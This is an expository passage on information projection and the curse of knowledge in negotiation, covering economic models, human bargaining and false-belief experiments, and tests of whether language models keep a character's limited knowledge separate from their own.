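A negotiator must often decide whether to believe what someone with a stake in the deal says about quality or market prices. Madarász models this with an adviser who knows whether an asset is good or bad, which are equally likely. The adviser earns a bonus whenever he calls the asset good, but pays a larger penalty if the investor checks and catches him lying. The investor knows about the bonus and the penalty, and only she knows what checking would cost her.

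Without projection bias, the adviser tells the truth about good assets and lies about some of the bad ones. Investors who can check his claims cheaply do so, and the rest discount them by the right amount. Favorable reports make investors more optimistic and unfavorable ones more pessimistic, but on average they still believe half the assets are good.

An investor who projects thinks that the adviser may know her cost of checking and may have adjusted his honesty to it. If she can check at a fairly low cost, she thinks he would be very unlikely to lie to her. If she can't afford to check, she thinks he will take advantage of that by lying. The adviser doesn't actually know her cost, so he lies to all investors at the same rate.

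Some numbers show who gets it wrong. Set the penalty at 1 and the bonus at 0.4, spread the investors' checking costs evenly between 0 and 0.4, and measure an investor's loss by the square of the error in her belief. Let ρ be 0.5 for investors and zero for the adviser. Solving Madarász's equilibrium conditions, he lies about 28% of the bad assets, so a favorable report is true 78% of the time. Investors see it differently:

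| Cost of checking | Does she check a favorable report? | How likely she thinks it is to be true before checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Sometimes | 86% |
| 0.20 | Sometimes | 72% |
| 0.30 | Never | 61% |

Investors whose cost of checking is below about 0.11 always check, so they learn the truth. Those with costs between 0.11 and 0.17 believe and invest too much, and those above 0.17 believe too little. The credulous investors, whom Madarász calls "MBA types", therefore have some expertise but not enough to check everything.

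With a stronger bias of ρ = 0.9, the adviser does best by calling every asset good, so a favorable report contains no information and investors should give it a 50% chance of being true. Investors who never check correctly expect him to do this, but the investor with a checking cost of 0.12 still gives the report an 86% chance of being true. Madarász calls this *uniform credulity*, because many investors are too trusting and none are too skeptical any more. A larger bonus, or an asset that is harder to evaluate, can produce the same result at a lower ρ.

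Disclosing the conflict of interest does not help, because investors in this model already know about the adviser's bonus. Their mistake is about what the adviser knows about them, which disclosing his pay does not correct. Disclosure does help in a model by the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani, where naive investors behave as if the adviser had no conflict of interest. A rule that requires an agent to reveal who pays it could therefore protect a counterpart that hasn't thought about incentives, but not one that projects.

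According to Madarász, limiting the bonus does more. Abolishing it restores honest advice. A partial cap makes investors with moderate expertise less credulous but makes those with little expertise even more disbelieving.

Projection may also cause the conflict of interest. Suppose the asset's owner decides how large a bonus to offer. The bonus can raise investors' average opinion of the asset only if they project, so it would be wasted money if they were unbiased. When investors do project, the owner pays the bonus if the market is large enough. Madarász predicts that average optimism could then jump when the market passes a critical size and collapse when it shrinks again.

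All of this holds only if the risk of a check keeps the adviser honest. Projection makes no difference if everyone can check for free, if nobody can check, or if the bonus is larger than the penalty. A buyer's agent is in the position of the moderately expert investor if it can verify a quoted market price with an easy search and assumes that the seller's agent knows this. It might skip the search because it thinks nobody would lie to an agent that could find out so easily.

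The informed side can also be biased, with less predictable results. *Information Provision and the Curse of Knowledge* analyzes a founder who has to spend resources to inform an outside investor. If the curse concerns the content of her message, she provides less information and both sides tend to earn less. If it concerns the context of the message, she may produce more information and the investment decisions may improve, although the conflict of interest between her and the investor can also get worse.

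### Where value is lost and where it changes hands

Projection destroys value most clearly in the joint project where either firm could make the first move, because partners who both want to go ahead never start. False antagonism appears even in projects where projection raises investment, so two agents could sign a good contract and still think worse of each other than they should. Measuring only the contract's value would not reveal this, and the damage might appear only in their next negotiation.

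The haggling buyer is exploitable, but her mistake can make trade more efficient. If the buyer in the two-price example waits, the sale happens a round late and its $0.80 of surplus is worth only $0.72, which she and the seller split evenly. If she projects and buys at once, the sale creates the full $0.80. Her share falls from $0.36 to $0.20 and the seller's rises from $0.36 to $0.60. Her bias would look like an improvement if an experiment recorded only how often and how quickly agents reached a deal, so experiments also need to record the price.

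Advisers can exploit credulous investors too, but here their gain comes with real waste because the investors put too much money into bad assets. Hearing advice never makes an unbiased investor worse off on average, but Madarász finds that it can leave biased investors worse off than no advice.

The rules of a sale can also determine whether projection matters. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, bidders normally bid less than the item is worth to them. A bidder who thinks her rivals know her value expects the weaker ones to bid higher, so she may raise her own bid, and the seller gains. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, her best bid is what the item is worth to her, whatever her rivals know. Madarász proves more generally that projection leaves an equilibrium intact if no player would want to change her action after learning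 everyone's private information.

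## Experiments with people

Some of the effects above occur with only a little projection, but others require a lot. For example, the haggling buyer stops waiting for a lower price only when ρ exceeds 4/9. To estimate ρ in people, experimenters have asked participants with private information to predict what people without it will do. They have also watched people trade, which is closer to negotiation but makes the mistaken belief harder to isolate.

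### Forecasting what less-informed people will do

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber made the curse of knowledge a topic in economics with a forecasting experiment. They told participants how much various companies had earned, then asked them to estimate what earnings a less-informed group had predicted. Participants would have made better estimates by ignoring the true figures, but they couldn't.

Camerer and his colleagues also ran the task as a market, in which informed people traded assets whose payout depended on the uninformed group's predictions. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* reports that market forces cut the error by about half. One plausible reason for the reduction is that traders who overvalue an asset lose money to those who don't, and sales by the less biased traders pull the price down. Two parties negotiating alone have no other traders to correct the price, so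 the individual error is probably a better guide to their behavior.

A forecast like this can be turned into an estimate of ρ. Suppose people without a certain piece of information succeed at a task at rate U, and people with it succeed at rate I. A forecaster who gives probability ρ to the others having the information expects them to succeed at the rate

forecast = (1 − ρ) × U + ρ × I,

which rearranges to

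ρ = (forecast − U) / (I − U).

If uninformed people succeed 40% of the time, informed people succeed 80% of the time, and an informed forecaster predicts 50% for the uninformed, then ρ = 10/40 = 0.25. The forecast is a quarter of the way from the uninformed rate, which is the correct answer, to the informed rate.

An experiment with tapped songs gives a much larger value of ρ. *Asymmetric information and the curse of knowledge* describes how Elizabeth Newton had students tap out the rhythm of a well-known song while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would identify 50% of the songs, but they identified only 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. If a listener who already knew the title would always name it correctly, ρ is 47.5/97.5, or about 0.49.

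That figure is probably too high, because it counts every kind of optimism as projection. The tappers might have overrated their tapping, or the listeners' ear for music, without imagining that anyone else could hear the tune in their heads. Researchers can correct for this by having a second group make the same forecast without the information. Suppose the uninformed forecasters in the first example say 45% when the true rate is 40%. Half of the informed forecasters' ten-point error is then ordinary optimism, and ρ falls to (50 − 45)/(80 − 45), or about 0.14.

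The estimator also fails completely when the information doesn't change what people do, since I − U is then zero. For example, it can't be used on a buyer who accepts any price up to her ceiling, whether or not she knows the seller's floor. The formula also can't separate information projection from the curse of knowledge, so strictly it measures how far people behave *as if* they projected.

### Principals who have seen the solution

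The best test of projection equilibrium in people comes from Danz, Madarász and Wang. They asked participants acting as principals to forecast how well others, acting as agents, would do at a task. Some principals had seen the solution, but the agents had not. The first version of the study, *Biases of Others* (Madarász, Danz and Wang, 2014), found that better-informed principals overestimated how much agents would act as if they were better informed too.

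Madarasz and colleagues also found, more unusually, that the agents expected the principals to make this mistake. This showed both in what the agents said the principals would forecast and in the incentive scheme the agents chose. The choice of scheme is informative because if the principal expects a 50% success rate when the true rate is 40%, an agent's normal result will look disappointing. An agent who anticipates this has a reason to avoid pay that depends on how her result compares with the principal's expectation.

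Like Judith in the card game, the agents should anticipate only part of the error. With the same numbers and ρ = 0.25 for everyone, the principal forecasts 50%, ten points too high. The agent expects an error of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points and guesses that the principal will forecast 47.5%.

An experimenter can now estimate ρ in two ways. The principal's forecast gives 10/40 = 0.25. The agent anticipated three quarters of the principal's error and missed the other quarter, which again gives 0.25. An agent who expected no projection would guess 40%, and one who understood it perfectly would guess 50%.

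Madarász and colleagues found this close agreement across the whole distribution of each quantity among participants, which is a harder test than comparing two averages. An average ρ of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the participants project completely and the rest not at all. In a summary of a talk on the study, Madarasz (2019) reports that most people are partially biased and partially anticipate others' bias.

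This result is as good evidence of projection as any experiment on people provides. The experimenters decided who had the information, asked for the beliefs directly, and tested a prediction that could easily have failed. It is less clear whether the result carries over to price limits. A principal who has seen the answer to a puzzle may think the agent could work it out, because puzzles look easy once solved. A buyer can't work out the seller's floor of $1.00 by thinking harder, so one possible cause of the principals' mistake is missing from a price negotiation.

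The same kind of error can also affect who gets to make a decision. In *On the Failure of Hindsight-Biased Principals to Delegate Optimally*, Danz, Kübler and colleagues (2015) asked people during the 2010 football World Cup to predict various outcomes, and later to recall their predictions. They measured each person's hindsight bias by the gap between the two, and the paper concludes that biased principals delegate badly. But misremembering your own predictions is a mistake about yourself, so this supports the general psychology more than it supports a particular ρ for dealing with an opponent.

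### Buying something when only the seller knows the quality

In trading experiments, participants name a price instead of making a forecast. In the best-known one, from *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984), a seller owns an item whose quality q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The item is worth q to the seller and q + 30 to the buyer, so every trade creates a surplus of 30. Only the seller knows q. The buyer names one price b, which the seller accepts or rejects.

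The seller should accept whenever q is below b. This happens with probability b/100, and the items that change hands have an average quality of b/2. The buyer's expected gain is therefore

(b/100) × (b/2 + 30 − b) = (b/100) × (30 − b/2).

This is largest at b = 30, where it equals 4.5. If she bids more than 60, she loses money on average, because most of the items she gets with a high bid are worth less than she pays.

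Now let the buyer project her ignorance, giving probability ρ to a seller who doesn't know q either. She thinks a bid of 50 would secure any item from such a seller, and here the item would be worth 80 to her on average. The two bids worth comparing give her these expected gains:

- a bid of 30 gives (1 − ρ) × 4.5, because the imaginary ignorant seller turns it down;
- a bid of 50 gives (1 − ρ) × 2.5 + ρ × 30.

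The second is larger once ρ is above 1/16, or 6.25%. Madarász states the threshold as 1/41, but his own payoff formula gives 1/16. The correction makes little difference to his argument, since a slight bias still moves the bid from 30 to 50. The bid goes no higher because the imaginary seller would already accept 50.

The bids did bunch at 50, as the model predicts. According to Madarász's account of the data, 70% of buyers bid between 50 and 80, and a significant fraction bid above 60. The model doesn't predict the bids above 60, and Madarász's defence of them is rather weak. He points out that a buyer who projects enough expects to make money on any bid below 80. This explains why she wouldn't be afraid to bid 70, but not why she would offer that much to a seller she believes would take 50.

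The bids at 50 also have a simpler explanation. Fifty is the average quality and the midpoint of the scale, so a buyer might choose it without having any theory of what the seller knows. These data are consistent with ignorance projection, but I doubt that anyone could conclude more from them without asking the buyers what they believed.

Whatever its cause, overbidding increases the total surplus here. Raising the bid from 30 to 50 increases the chance of a trade from 30% to 50%, so the average surplus rises from 9 to 15. The buyer's share falls from 4.5 to 2.5, while the seller's rises from 4.5 to 12.5. At a bid of 70, trade is even more likely, but the buyer loses 3.5 on average and the seller gains 24.5.

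### When the informed seller names the price

Samuelson and Bazerman also let the seller make the single offer. This version is more relevant to information projection because the party making the offer now has the private information. By Madarász's account, half of the sellers asked for exactly q + 30, the item's value to the buyer. Nearly all the rest asked for a price between q and q + 30, and buyers almost always accepted such prices.

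The sellers asked for less than they could have got. A seller with a worthless item asked for 30 or less, even though the buyer couldn't know it was worthless and buyers were accepting much higher prices from other sellers. Samuelson and Bazerman attributed this to informed sellers acting as if uninformed buyers were informed too. If buyers could see the quality, q, sellers could get at most q + 30, which is 30 for a worthless item.

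A seller needs to project heavily for this to be his best plan. Suppose buyers take every price at face value and would pay 130 to someone who seems to have an item of quality 100. The seller with the worthless item can get 30 for certain, or ask for 130 and get it only if the buyer is uninformed, which he thinks has probability 1 − ρ. He settles for 30 only if (1 − ρ) × 130 is no more than 30, so ρ has to be at least 10/13, or about 0.77, which is about three times the 0.25 in the forecasting example.

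An unbiased seller might also ask for exactly q + 30 if buyers were suspicious enough of high prices. If buyers always accepted 30, but accepted 60 only 37% of the time and 130 only 4% of the time, the seller with the worthless item would earn 30 by asking 30 and an average of 22 by asking 60. With the right acceptance curve, every seller would earn the most on average by asking q + 30. But buyers would then buy only 29% of the items, which is far from the near-uniform acceptance in the experiment.

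The main remaining alternative explanation is honesty. Some people don't like to ask a price that implies an item is good when they know it is bad, and they would behave just like sellers who think the buyer can see the quality. Information projection fits the seller-offer data better than the standard theory does, but the data don't show that the sellers mistakenly believed buyers could see the quality.

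### Cursed equilibrium as a rival explanation

The leading alternative explanation for these trading experiments is *cursed equilibrium*, introduced in *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2002). It is distinct from the curse of knowledge. A cursed player correctly predicts how often others will take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. The parameter χ measures this error, from 0, where the player is fully rational, to 1, where she sees no connection between actions and information.

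In Eyster and Rabin's example, a used car is on sale for $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The seller knows which it is and will sell only if it is a lemon. A cursed buyer assigns probability χ/2 to getting a good car, so she values the deal at $1,500 × χ and buys if χ is above 2/3. She knows that the seller has inspected the car but fails to consider why he is willing to sell it.

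A buyer with ignorance projection makes a different mistake, since she thinks the seller may not know what he is selling. Both mistakes lead to bad bids, but not to the same bids. In Samuelson and Bazerman's game, a cursed buyer thinks her expected gain from a bid of b is

(b/100) × [(1 − χ)(b/2 + 30) + χ × 80 − b],

and her best bid is (30 + 50χ)/(1 + χ). This rises from 30 when she is rational to only 40 when she is fully cursed, so cursed equilibrium can't account for the bunching at 50.

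Charles Holt and Roger Sherman (1994) provided a better comparison by varying the range of possible qualities between treatments, so that the same mistake should raise the bid in one, lower it in another and leave it unchanged in a third. The item was worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller. Sheryl Ball, Max Bazerman and John Carroll (1991) used the same multiple with qualities from 0 to 1, and let people play twenty times. Eyster and Rabin give the average bids from both experiments. In each, a buyer who projects would bid the average quality.

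| Range of quality | Unbiased bid | Fully cursed bid | Projecting bid | Average actual bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.03 |
| 1.5 to 6 | 3 | 3.56 | 3.75 | 3.78 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.57, falling to 0.55 |

Wherever the two theories disagree, the actual bids are closer to the projecting bid. Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that cursed equilibrium does not adequately describe Holt and Sherman's subjects, who strayed too far from the rational bid.

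The amount of projection needed is modest, though not always as small as Madarász says. For qualities from 1.5 to 6, his formula implies the 1.6% threshold he gives. For qualities from 0.5 to 1, it implies 20%, but he gives 7%. In that treatment the bid also falls gradually from 1 as ρ rises, rather than jumping as he says, and at 7% it would still be about 0.92, well above the 0.74 that people bid. The last treatment in the table also needs 20%.

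The close fit to four averages can't show whether people believed the seller was ignorant or just bid the average quality without thinking about the seller at all. Cursed equilibrium also applies to many other settings, including auctions, voting and signalling. In the published version, Eyster and Rabin (2005) report that it fits a broad range of experimental data better than Bayesian Nash equilibrium does.

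Holt and Sherman's third treatment also shows that the same mistake can destroy value. When quality runs from 0.5 to 1, a rational buyer bids 1 and always gets the item. A buyer who bids 0.75 gets it half the time and misses the best items. Her expected gain falls by a quarter, from 0.125 to 0.094, but total surplus falls by 58%, and sellers who are never offered a price they can accept bear most of that loss.

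### Telling the two accounts apart

One way to separate the theories is to offer people an item that is always worth less to them than to the seller. A cursed buyer still bids. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the item is worth 80% as much to the buyer as to the seller, a fully cursed buyer offers 0.20, even though every possible trade loses her money. Projection predicts a bid of zero, because even a seller who didn't know the quality wouldn't accept a price low enough for the buyer to profit. Eyster and Rabin knew of no evidence on this case and thought their own prediction, that buyers would bid, was somewhat unlikely.

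The experiment could also ask buyers how likely the seller is to accept. With qualities from 0 to 1, a seller accepts a bid of 0.50 half the time. A buyer with ρ = 0.25 expects 62.5%, because she thinks an ignorant seller would always accept. Madarász suggests that a fully cursed buyer would be certain of acceptance. This seems to be a mistake, since cursed players in Eyster and Rabin's definition get the overall acceptance rate right. Only the projecting buyer should be overconfident, so this one extra question would distinguish projection from cursedness.

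Eyster and Rabin prove the difference that is most useful for price bargaining. Cursed equilibrium is the same as ordinary equilibrium if learning the other side's private information wouldn't change what a player expects to gain from any combination of actions. This condition holds when each side has a secret price limit and cares only about its own profit. Cursedness is therefore a serious rival explanation when the secret is the quality of a used car, but it doesn't explain a rice seller's fear that the buyer knows the lowest price it would accept.

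It doesn't explain the informed sellers in Samuelson and Bazerman's second game either. The buyer there has no private information, so the seller has no connection to overlook. If the buyers were fully cursed, they would learn nothing from the price and would pay up to 80 for any item. Every seller who valued his item at less than 80 should then have asked for 80, but half of them asked for q + 30.

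Other work attributes the winner's curse to the difficulty of reasoning about something that hasn't happened yet, such as the seller saying yes, rather than to either kind of belief. Cohen and Li (2022) revised cursed equilibrium to reflect this. In their version, players neglect what they could learn from hypothetical events but do draw conclusions from events they observe. A buyer who has to name a price therefore neglects what the seller's acceptance would reveal, because it is still hypothetical, while a buyer who responds to the seller's price can learn from it.

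If that is right, people should overbid just as much against a machine that accepts any bid above the item's value, even though there is no seller whose knowledge they could misjudge. It would also explain why practice helps so little. Ball and her colleagues told participants their earnings after every round, but the average bid fell only from 0.57 to 0.55. A buyer who bids 0.55 loses about 0.08 a round.

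### Negotiators and their hidden preferences

Real negotiators talk, which gives them a further reason to think the other side knows their secrets. In experiments on the illusion of transparency by Van Boven and his colleagues, negotiators overestimated how much their partners had worked out about their preferences.

The estimator of ρ can be applied to a gap like this. Suppose negotiators think there is a 60% chance that their partner has identified their most important issue, but only 40% of partners have. Someone who had been told the answer would be right every time, so the estimate of ρ is (60 − 40)/(100 − 40), or one third. Van Boven and his colleagues concluded that projection caused only part of the gap they found, so one third would be an upper limit on information projection in the example.

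In 1990, Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie found that many negotiators assumed the other side wanted the opposite of what they wanted. Some failed to notice issues on which both sides wanted the same thing. In the earlier example of the employer and the recruit who both prefer a May start, each would assume the other wanted a different month, and they might settle on June as a compromise.

This is evidence of mistaken beliefs about preferences, not of information projection, though people often cite it as a failure of perspective-taking. Projection could lead to the same bad deal if the recruit didn't mention May because she thought the employer already knew. An experimenter who sees only the June contract can't tell which mistake produced it.

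Separate experiments study mistakes about what others want. In *Failures in Forecasting*, people who had been working on a tedious task predicted how willing other workers would be to continue. They projected their own current tastes onto workers who were clearly fresher or more tired than they were. *Payment Design under Belief Disagreement* (2026), a theoretical paper on auctions, also distinguishes this error from information projection and does not treat evidence of the latter as support for its assumption about tastes.

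The evidence on conflict comes mostly from outside negotiation. Madarász describes an experiment in which students had to read a nearly incomprehensible text. Some could leave the room to ask for clarification, which would be embarrassing if everyone else had understood, and others were told they couldn't ask. None of the students who could ask did so, and they then rated their own understanding lower than other students'. Those who weren't allowed to ask didn't rate themselves lower.

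The comparison is a good one because silence is informative only when people could have spoken. The students knew that embarrassment had kept them quiet, but concluded that the others were quiet because they understood. Madarász's model of false antagonism predicts this pattern. But the students weren't asked whether they thought the others could tell that they were lost, so the experiment supports the claim that people misread silence but doesn't show why.

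## Tests of whether models keep their own knowledge apart from another's

Language models may not make the same mistakes as the people in these experiments, and researchers have tested them in two ways. Some tell a model a story that includes facts a character doesn't know, then ask what that character believes. Others have the model speak or act as the less-informed character and check whether it uses information the character lacks. Both draw on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. Many models that answer the question correctly still use information the character lacks when they speak as that character.

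### Asking where someone will look

Psychologists use the *false-belief task* to find out when children understand that a person can believe something untrue. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, give language models a version in which David puts wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The model must then complete a sentence such as "David thinks the wine is in the". The right answer is the garage, even though the model has read that the wine is in the fridge.

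When a task offers only two places to choose from, a slight bias toward the fridge may not change the answer. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom made the task more sensitive in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). In their story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants gave the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container.

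One group of participants learned only that the violin was now in "another container", a second that it was in the red one, and a third that it was in a purple one that stood somewhere else. Vicki knows none of this, so all three groups should have given the same answers.

In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014), people predicted where Vicki, who didn't know where a violin was, would look for it first, and they didn't keep their own knowledge apart from hers. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave red a 34% chance, against 23% among those who didn't know where it was. They gave blue 59%, against 71%. If Vicki had known where the violin was, she would certainly have looked there first, so the estimator from the forecasting experiments gives ρ = (34 − 23)/(100 − 23), or about 0.14.

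But a single ρ doesn't fit all the results. Birch and Bloom found no significant increase in the purple container's rating among people who knew the violin was there, although they should have rated it higher for the same reason. They concluded that knowledge distorts people's predictions only when it suggests something the other person might plausibly do. Vicki might go to the red container because it stands in the old spot, but she has no reason to try the purple one.

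The human effect is also smaller than it first seemed. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven larger experiments and estimated it at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. In the largest, the two ratings for red were 22% and 17%, which puts ρ at about 0.07. In one of the seven, people who knew the violin was in the purple container also rated red higher, which can't be because they thought Vicki knew what they knew. A later study, *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, estimated the effect at 0.31. The bias is probably real but weak in this task.

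### GPT-5 and the violin

Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested language models on the violin story in a paper for *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection from a workshop on theory of mind. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, at three levels of reasoning effort, and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Yongsatianchot ran 1,350 trials, varying the names, objects and colors.

GPT-5 gave the blue container a chance of almost exactly 100% in every condition and at every level of effort. Knowing the violin's location made no difference, so GPT-5's ρ in this task is zero.

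GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container, the correct answer, only 12% to 35%. It mostly spread its percentages over the places where the violin might be, as if the question were about the violin's location rather than Vicki's belief. GPT-4o did better when it knew where the violin was, giving blue about 77% on average, compared with 43% when it didn't know. This is the opposite of a curse of knowledge. When GPT-4o didn't know the location, it usually made the same mistake as GPT-4o-mini. When it did know, it put 100% on either blue or the container now standing in blue's old place. A low score on a false-belief question can therefore come from several kinds of confusion, only some of which involve attributing one's own knowledge to someone else.

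GPT-5's perfect score is less impressive because the prompt closely follows a well-known published experiment. When Yongsatianchot asked the models to predict how people would answer, research findings on such tasks appeared in about half of GPT-5's reasoning traces. These findings mostly came from simpler versions with two containers, so GPT-5 was probably not recalling the answer, but it did recognize the type of question.

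GPT-5 also overestimated how well people do the task. It predicted they would give blue 80% to 85%, but the human figures were 59% to 71%. An agent that makes this mistake might keep its own knowledge apart from its counterpart's and still not notice that a human seller is asking too little because he thinks his minimum price is obvious.

### Conversations in which someone misses an update

Negotiations are longer and messier than the stories used in some theory-of-mind tests. Facts change, and people may miss a message. *FANToM* (2023) moved theory-of-mind questions from stories to conversations, but its questions were mostly about facts that a model could find in one passage. In *DIAMONDS* (2025), Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues wrote questions whose answers depend on numbers that change throughout a conversation among four to seven people.

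In one conversation, a group is planning a science fair. Alex needs 15 handouts at $2 each, and raises this to 20 while Chen is out of the room. The full budget should include $40 for handouts, but Chen still thinks they will cost $30. The data set has 584 such conversations and 3,786 pairs of conversations and questions. An answer counts as correct if it is within 2% of the right number. The main results, in percent correct, were:

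| Model | Question about the whole conversation | Question about someone who has all the relevant facts | Question about someone who missed an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 78.4 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 54.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.2 | 51.6 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11.5 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well on questions about a well-informed participant as on questions about the whole conversation, so its difficulty was with participants who had missed updates. GPT-4o scored 19 points lower when asked about a participant who had all the facts than when asked about the whole conversation. Ghosh and colleagues estimate from a sample that about 9% of the items are faulty, too few to explain drops of this size.

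The low scores fit a curse of knowledge but don't establish one. A model that failed to account for Chen being out of the room would include the full $40, while a model that mixed up which changes Chen had heard might produce some other figure. Both answers are wrong, so the accuracy figures don't distinguish between these errors.

These models were also from 2024. GPT-4o did poorly on both the violin story and the conversations, so the two sets of results don't conflict. GPT-5 was tested only on the violin story, and its success there is weak evidence that it could follow a ten-round negotiation in which each side has missed something.

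### Knowing what someone knows without using it

A seller that knows the buyer hasn't seen its floor still has to predict what the buyer will do. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests this step separately. It uses short stories in which a character is unaware of something, but the text never says so with a word like "sees" or "believes". In one such story, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The model has to answer whether the shopper is likely to know that the milk is sour, what the shopper will do next, and how to judge that behavior.

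According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), frontier models in the original experiment got over 95% of the awareness questions right, but less than 50% of the behavior questions and less than 25% of the judgments. Each behavior question offered two options, one that fit a person who knew the hidden fact and one that fit a person who didn't, so a score below 50% means the models chose the knowing person's action more often than not. A curse of knowledge would produce this pattern, which appeared in models that had correctly answered that the person didn't know.

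*SimpleToM* concludes that inferring what someone knows and predicting how they will act on it are separate abilities in language models. The second matters more for a negotiator. Knowing that the buyer hasn't seen the $1.00 floor doesn't help the rice seller unless the seller also concludes that the buyer might accept $1.80.

### Speaking for a character who knows less

*SimpleToM* has the model answer questions about somebody else, while *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) has it speak as the less-informed person. Games and simulations often put a model in this position. The software gives the model that writes one character's lines a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, so the model reads things its character couldn't know.

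In one of the 480 scenes, Alex says that a glove is in the church, and the record marks the remark as inaudible to a volunteer called Mira. A companion then asks Mira what she has found out about the item and where it is. Playing Mira, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B replied that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church. When Zhang showed the model the same record in a separate conversation and asked whether Mira had heard the remark, it correctly answered no.

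Mira might have named the church by luck, so each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In the twin of this scene, a broom is in the stairwell. Zhang's measure, *net use*, is

net use = share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name the twin's fact.

A reply counts if it names either the object or the place. If 70% of replies mention the glove or the church and 3% mention the broom or the stairwell, net use is the difference, 67 percentage points. A character who always guesses the church is right in one version and wrong in the other, so such guesses cancel out. The automatic scoring agreed with human readers on 773 of 782 replies.

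Across 11 open-weight models of up to 40 billion parameters, net use of the fact in the hidden speech was 66.7 points when the character didn't speak the language and 72.2 points when the character couldn't hear. Every model scored above 45 points in both cases. When Zhang replaced the hidden speech with noise, almost no replies named the fact.

Misreading the record explains little of this leak. Ten of the 11 models correctly stated in at least 87% of scenes that the character couldn't understand the foreign speech. In the scenes where models got this right, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than overall. For unheard speech, nine models read the record correctly at least 87% of the time, but Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often misread it, so part of their leak comes from reading errors. Sometimes a character says they can't understand the speech and reveals its content in the same reply,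 as in "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

These models answer that Mira hadn't heard the remark, and then have her repeat it. Strictly, this is the curse of knowledge rather than information projection, because a model that projected its information would answer that she had heard it.

The leak also affects what characters do. When the companion asked only what to do next, net use was still 50 points. In another test, the character chose between two places to search, and switching the hidden fact from one place to the other changed how often the character chose a given place by 49 to 63 points. This result is more worrying for a negotiator, because an agent could keep its secret out of its messages and still let the secret improperly influence its offers.

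Zhang repeated the test with invented characters and other kinds of hidden information. Net use was 74.7 points for unheard speech, 72.0 for private messages to someone else, 60.6 for unseen actions and 35.6 for speech in an unknown language. Private messages are the closest of these to a negotiator's private prompt. In four of the models, the leak continued after four rounds of unrelated conversation.

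Telling the model more plainly what the character can't do helps, but not reliably. When Zhang added a sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language, net use fell by 33 points on average, but six of the 11 models still scored between 39 and 69.

### Which models leak

Most of the six leading proprietary models Zhang tested did far better. Zhang also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. The first column below gives the percentage of scenes in which the model correctly stated what the character could perceive. The other columns give net use in points, with the last showing the results after Zhang changed the prompt's format.

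| Model | Correct about the character | Unknown language | Unheard speech | Unheard speech, before and after a change of format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 → 13.0 |
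| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 → 67.2 |

When the character could understand the speech, the proprietary models reported its content about 99% of the time, so they weren't just refusing to talk. They had learned to tell whether the character could understand, which means a secret in the prompt doesn't inevitably leak. An experiment on small open-weight agents could therefore find an error that the best commercial agents rarely make.

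Results in the first column poorly predict those in the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-6 Sol both answered every question about the character correctly, but one leaked knowledge in most scenes and the other almost never did.

Increasing model size alone doesn't fix the problem. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for speech in an unknown language rose from 14 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 83 in the 9-billion-parameter model. In the Gemma 4 family, the smallest model scored 13, the 12-billion-parameter model 70, and the largest, with 31 billion parameters, 46. The smallest models may leak less only because they are worse at understanding the speech and using it in a reply. If so, a low score is a good sign only when the model also uses the information it is allowed to use.

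Reasoning before replying has mixed effects. With high-effort reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use fell from 26 points to 3, and its replies still included everything its character was allowed to know. Across seven open-weight models, reasoning made no difference on average for speech in an unknown language. For unheard speech, it lowered average net use by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B fell from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash worsened from 63 to 89 on speech in an unknown language. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that the character didn't understand the language, but its reply still revealed where a lost wallet was.

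Zhang tested the proprietary models on short scenes with one hidden fact, asked them only what had been said, and mostly used the lowest reasoning setting available. The models' near-zero scores might rise in a long negotiation with many facts to keep apart, but the low setting could also have made some models look worse than they are in normal use.

### How much depends on the layout of the prompt

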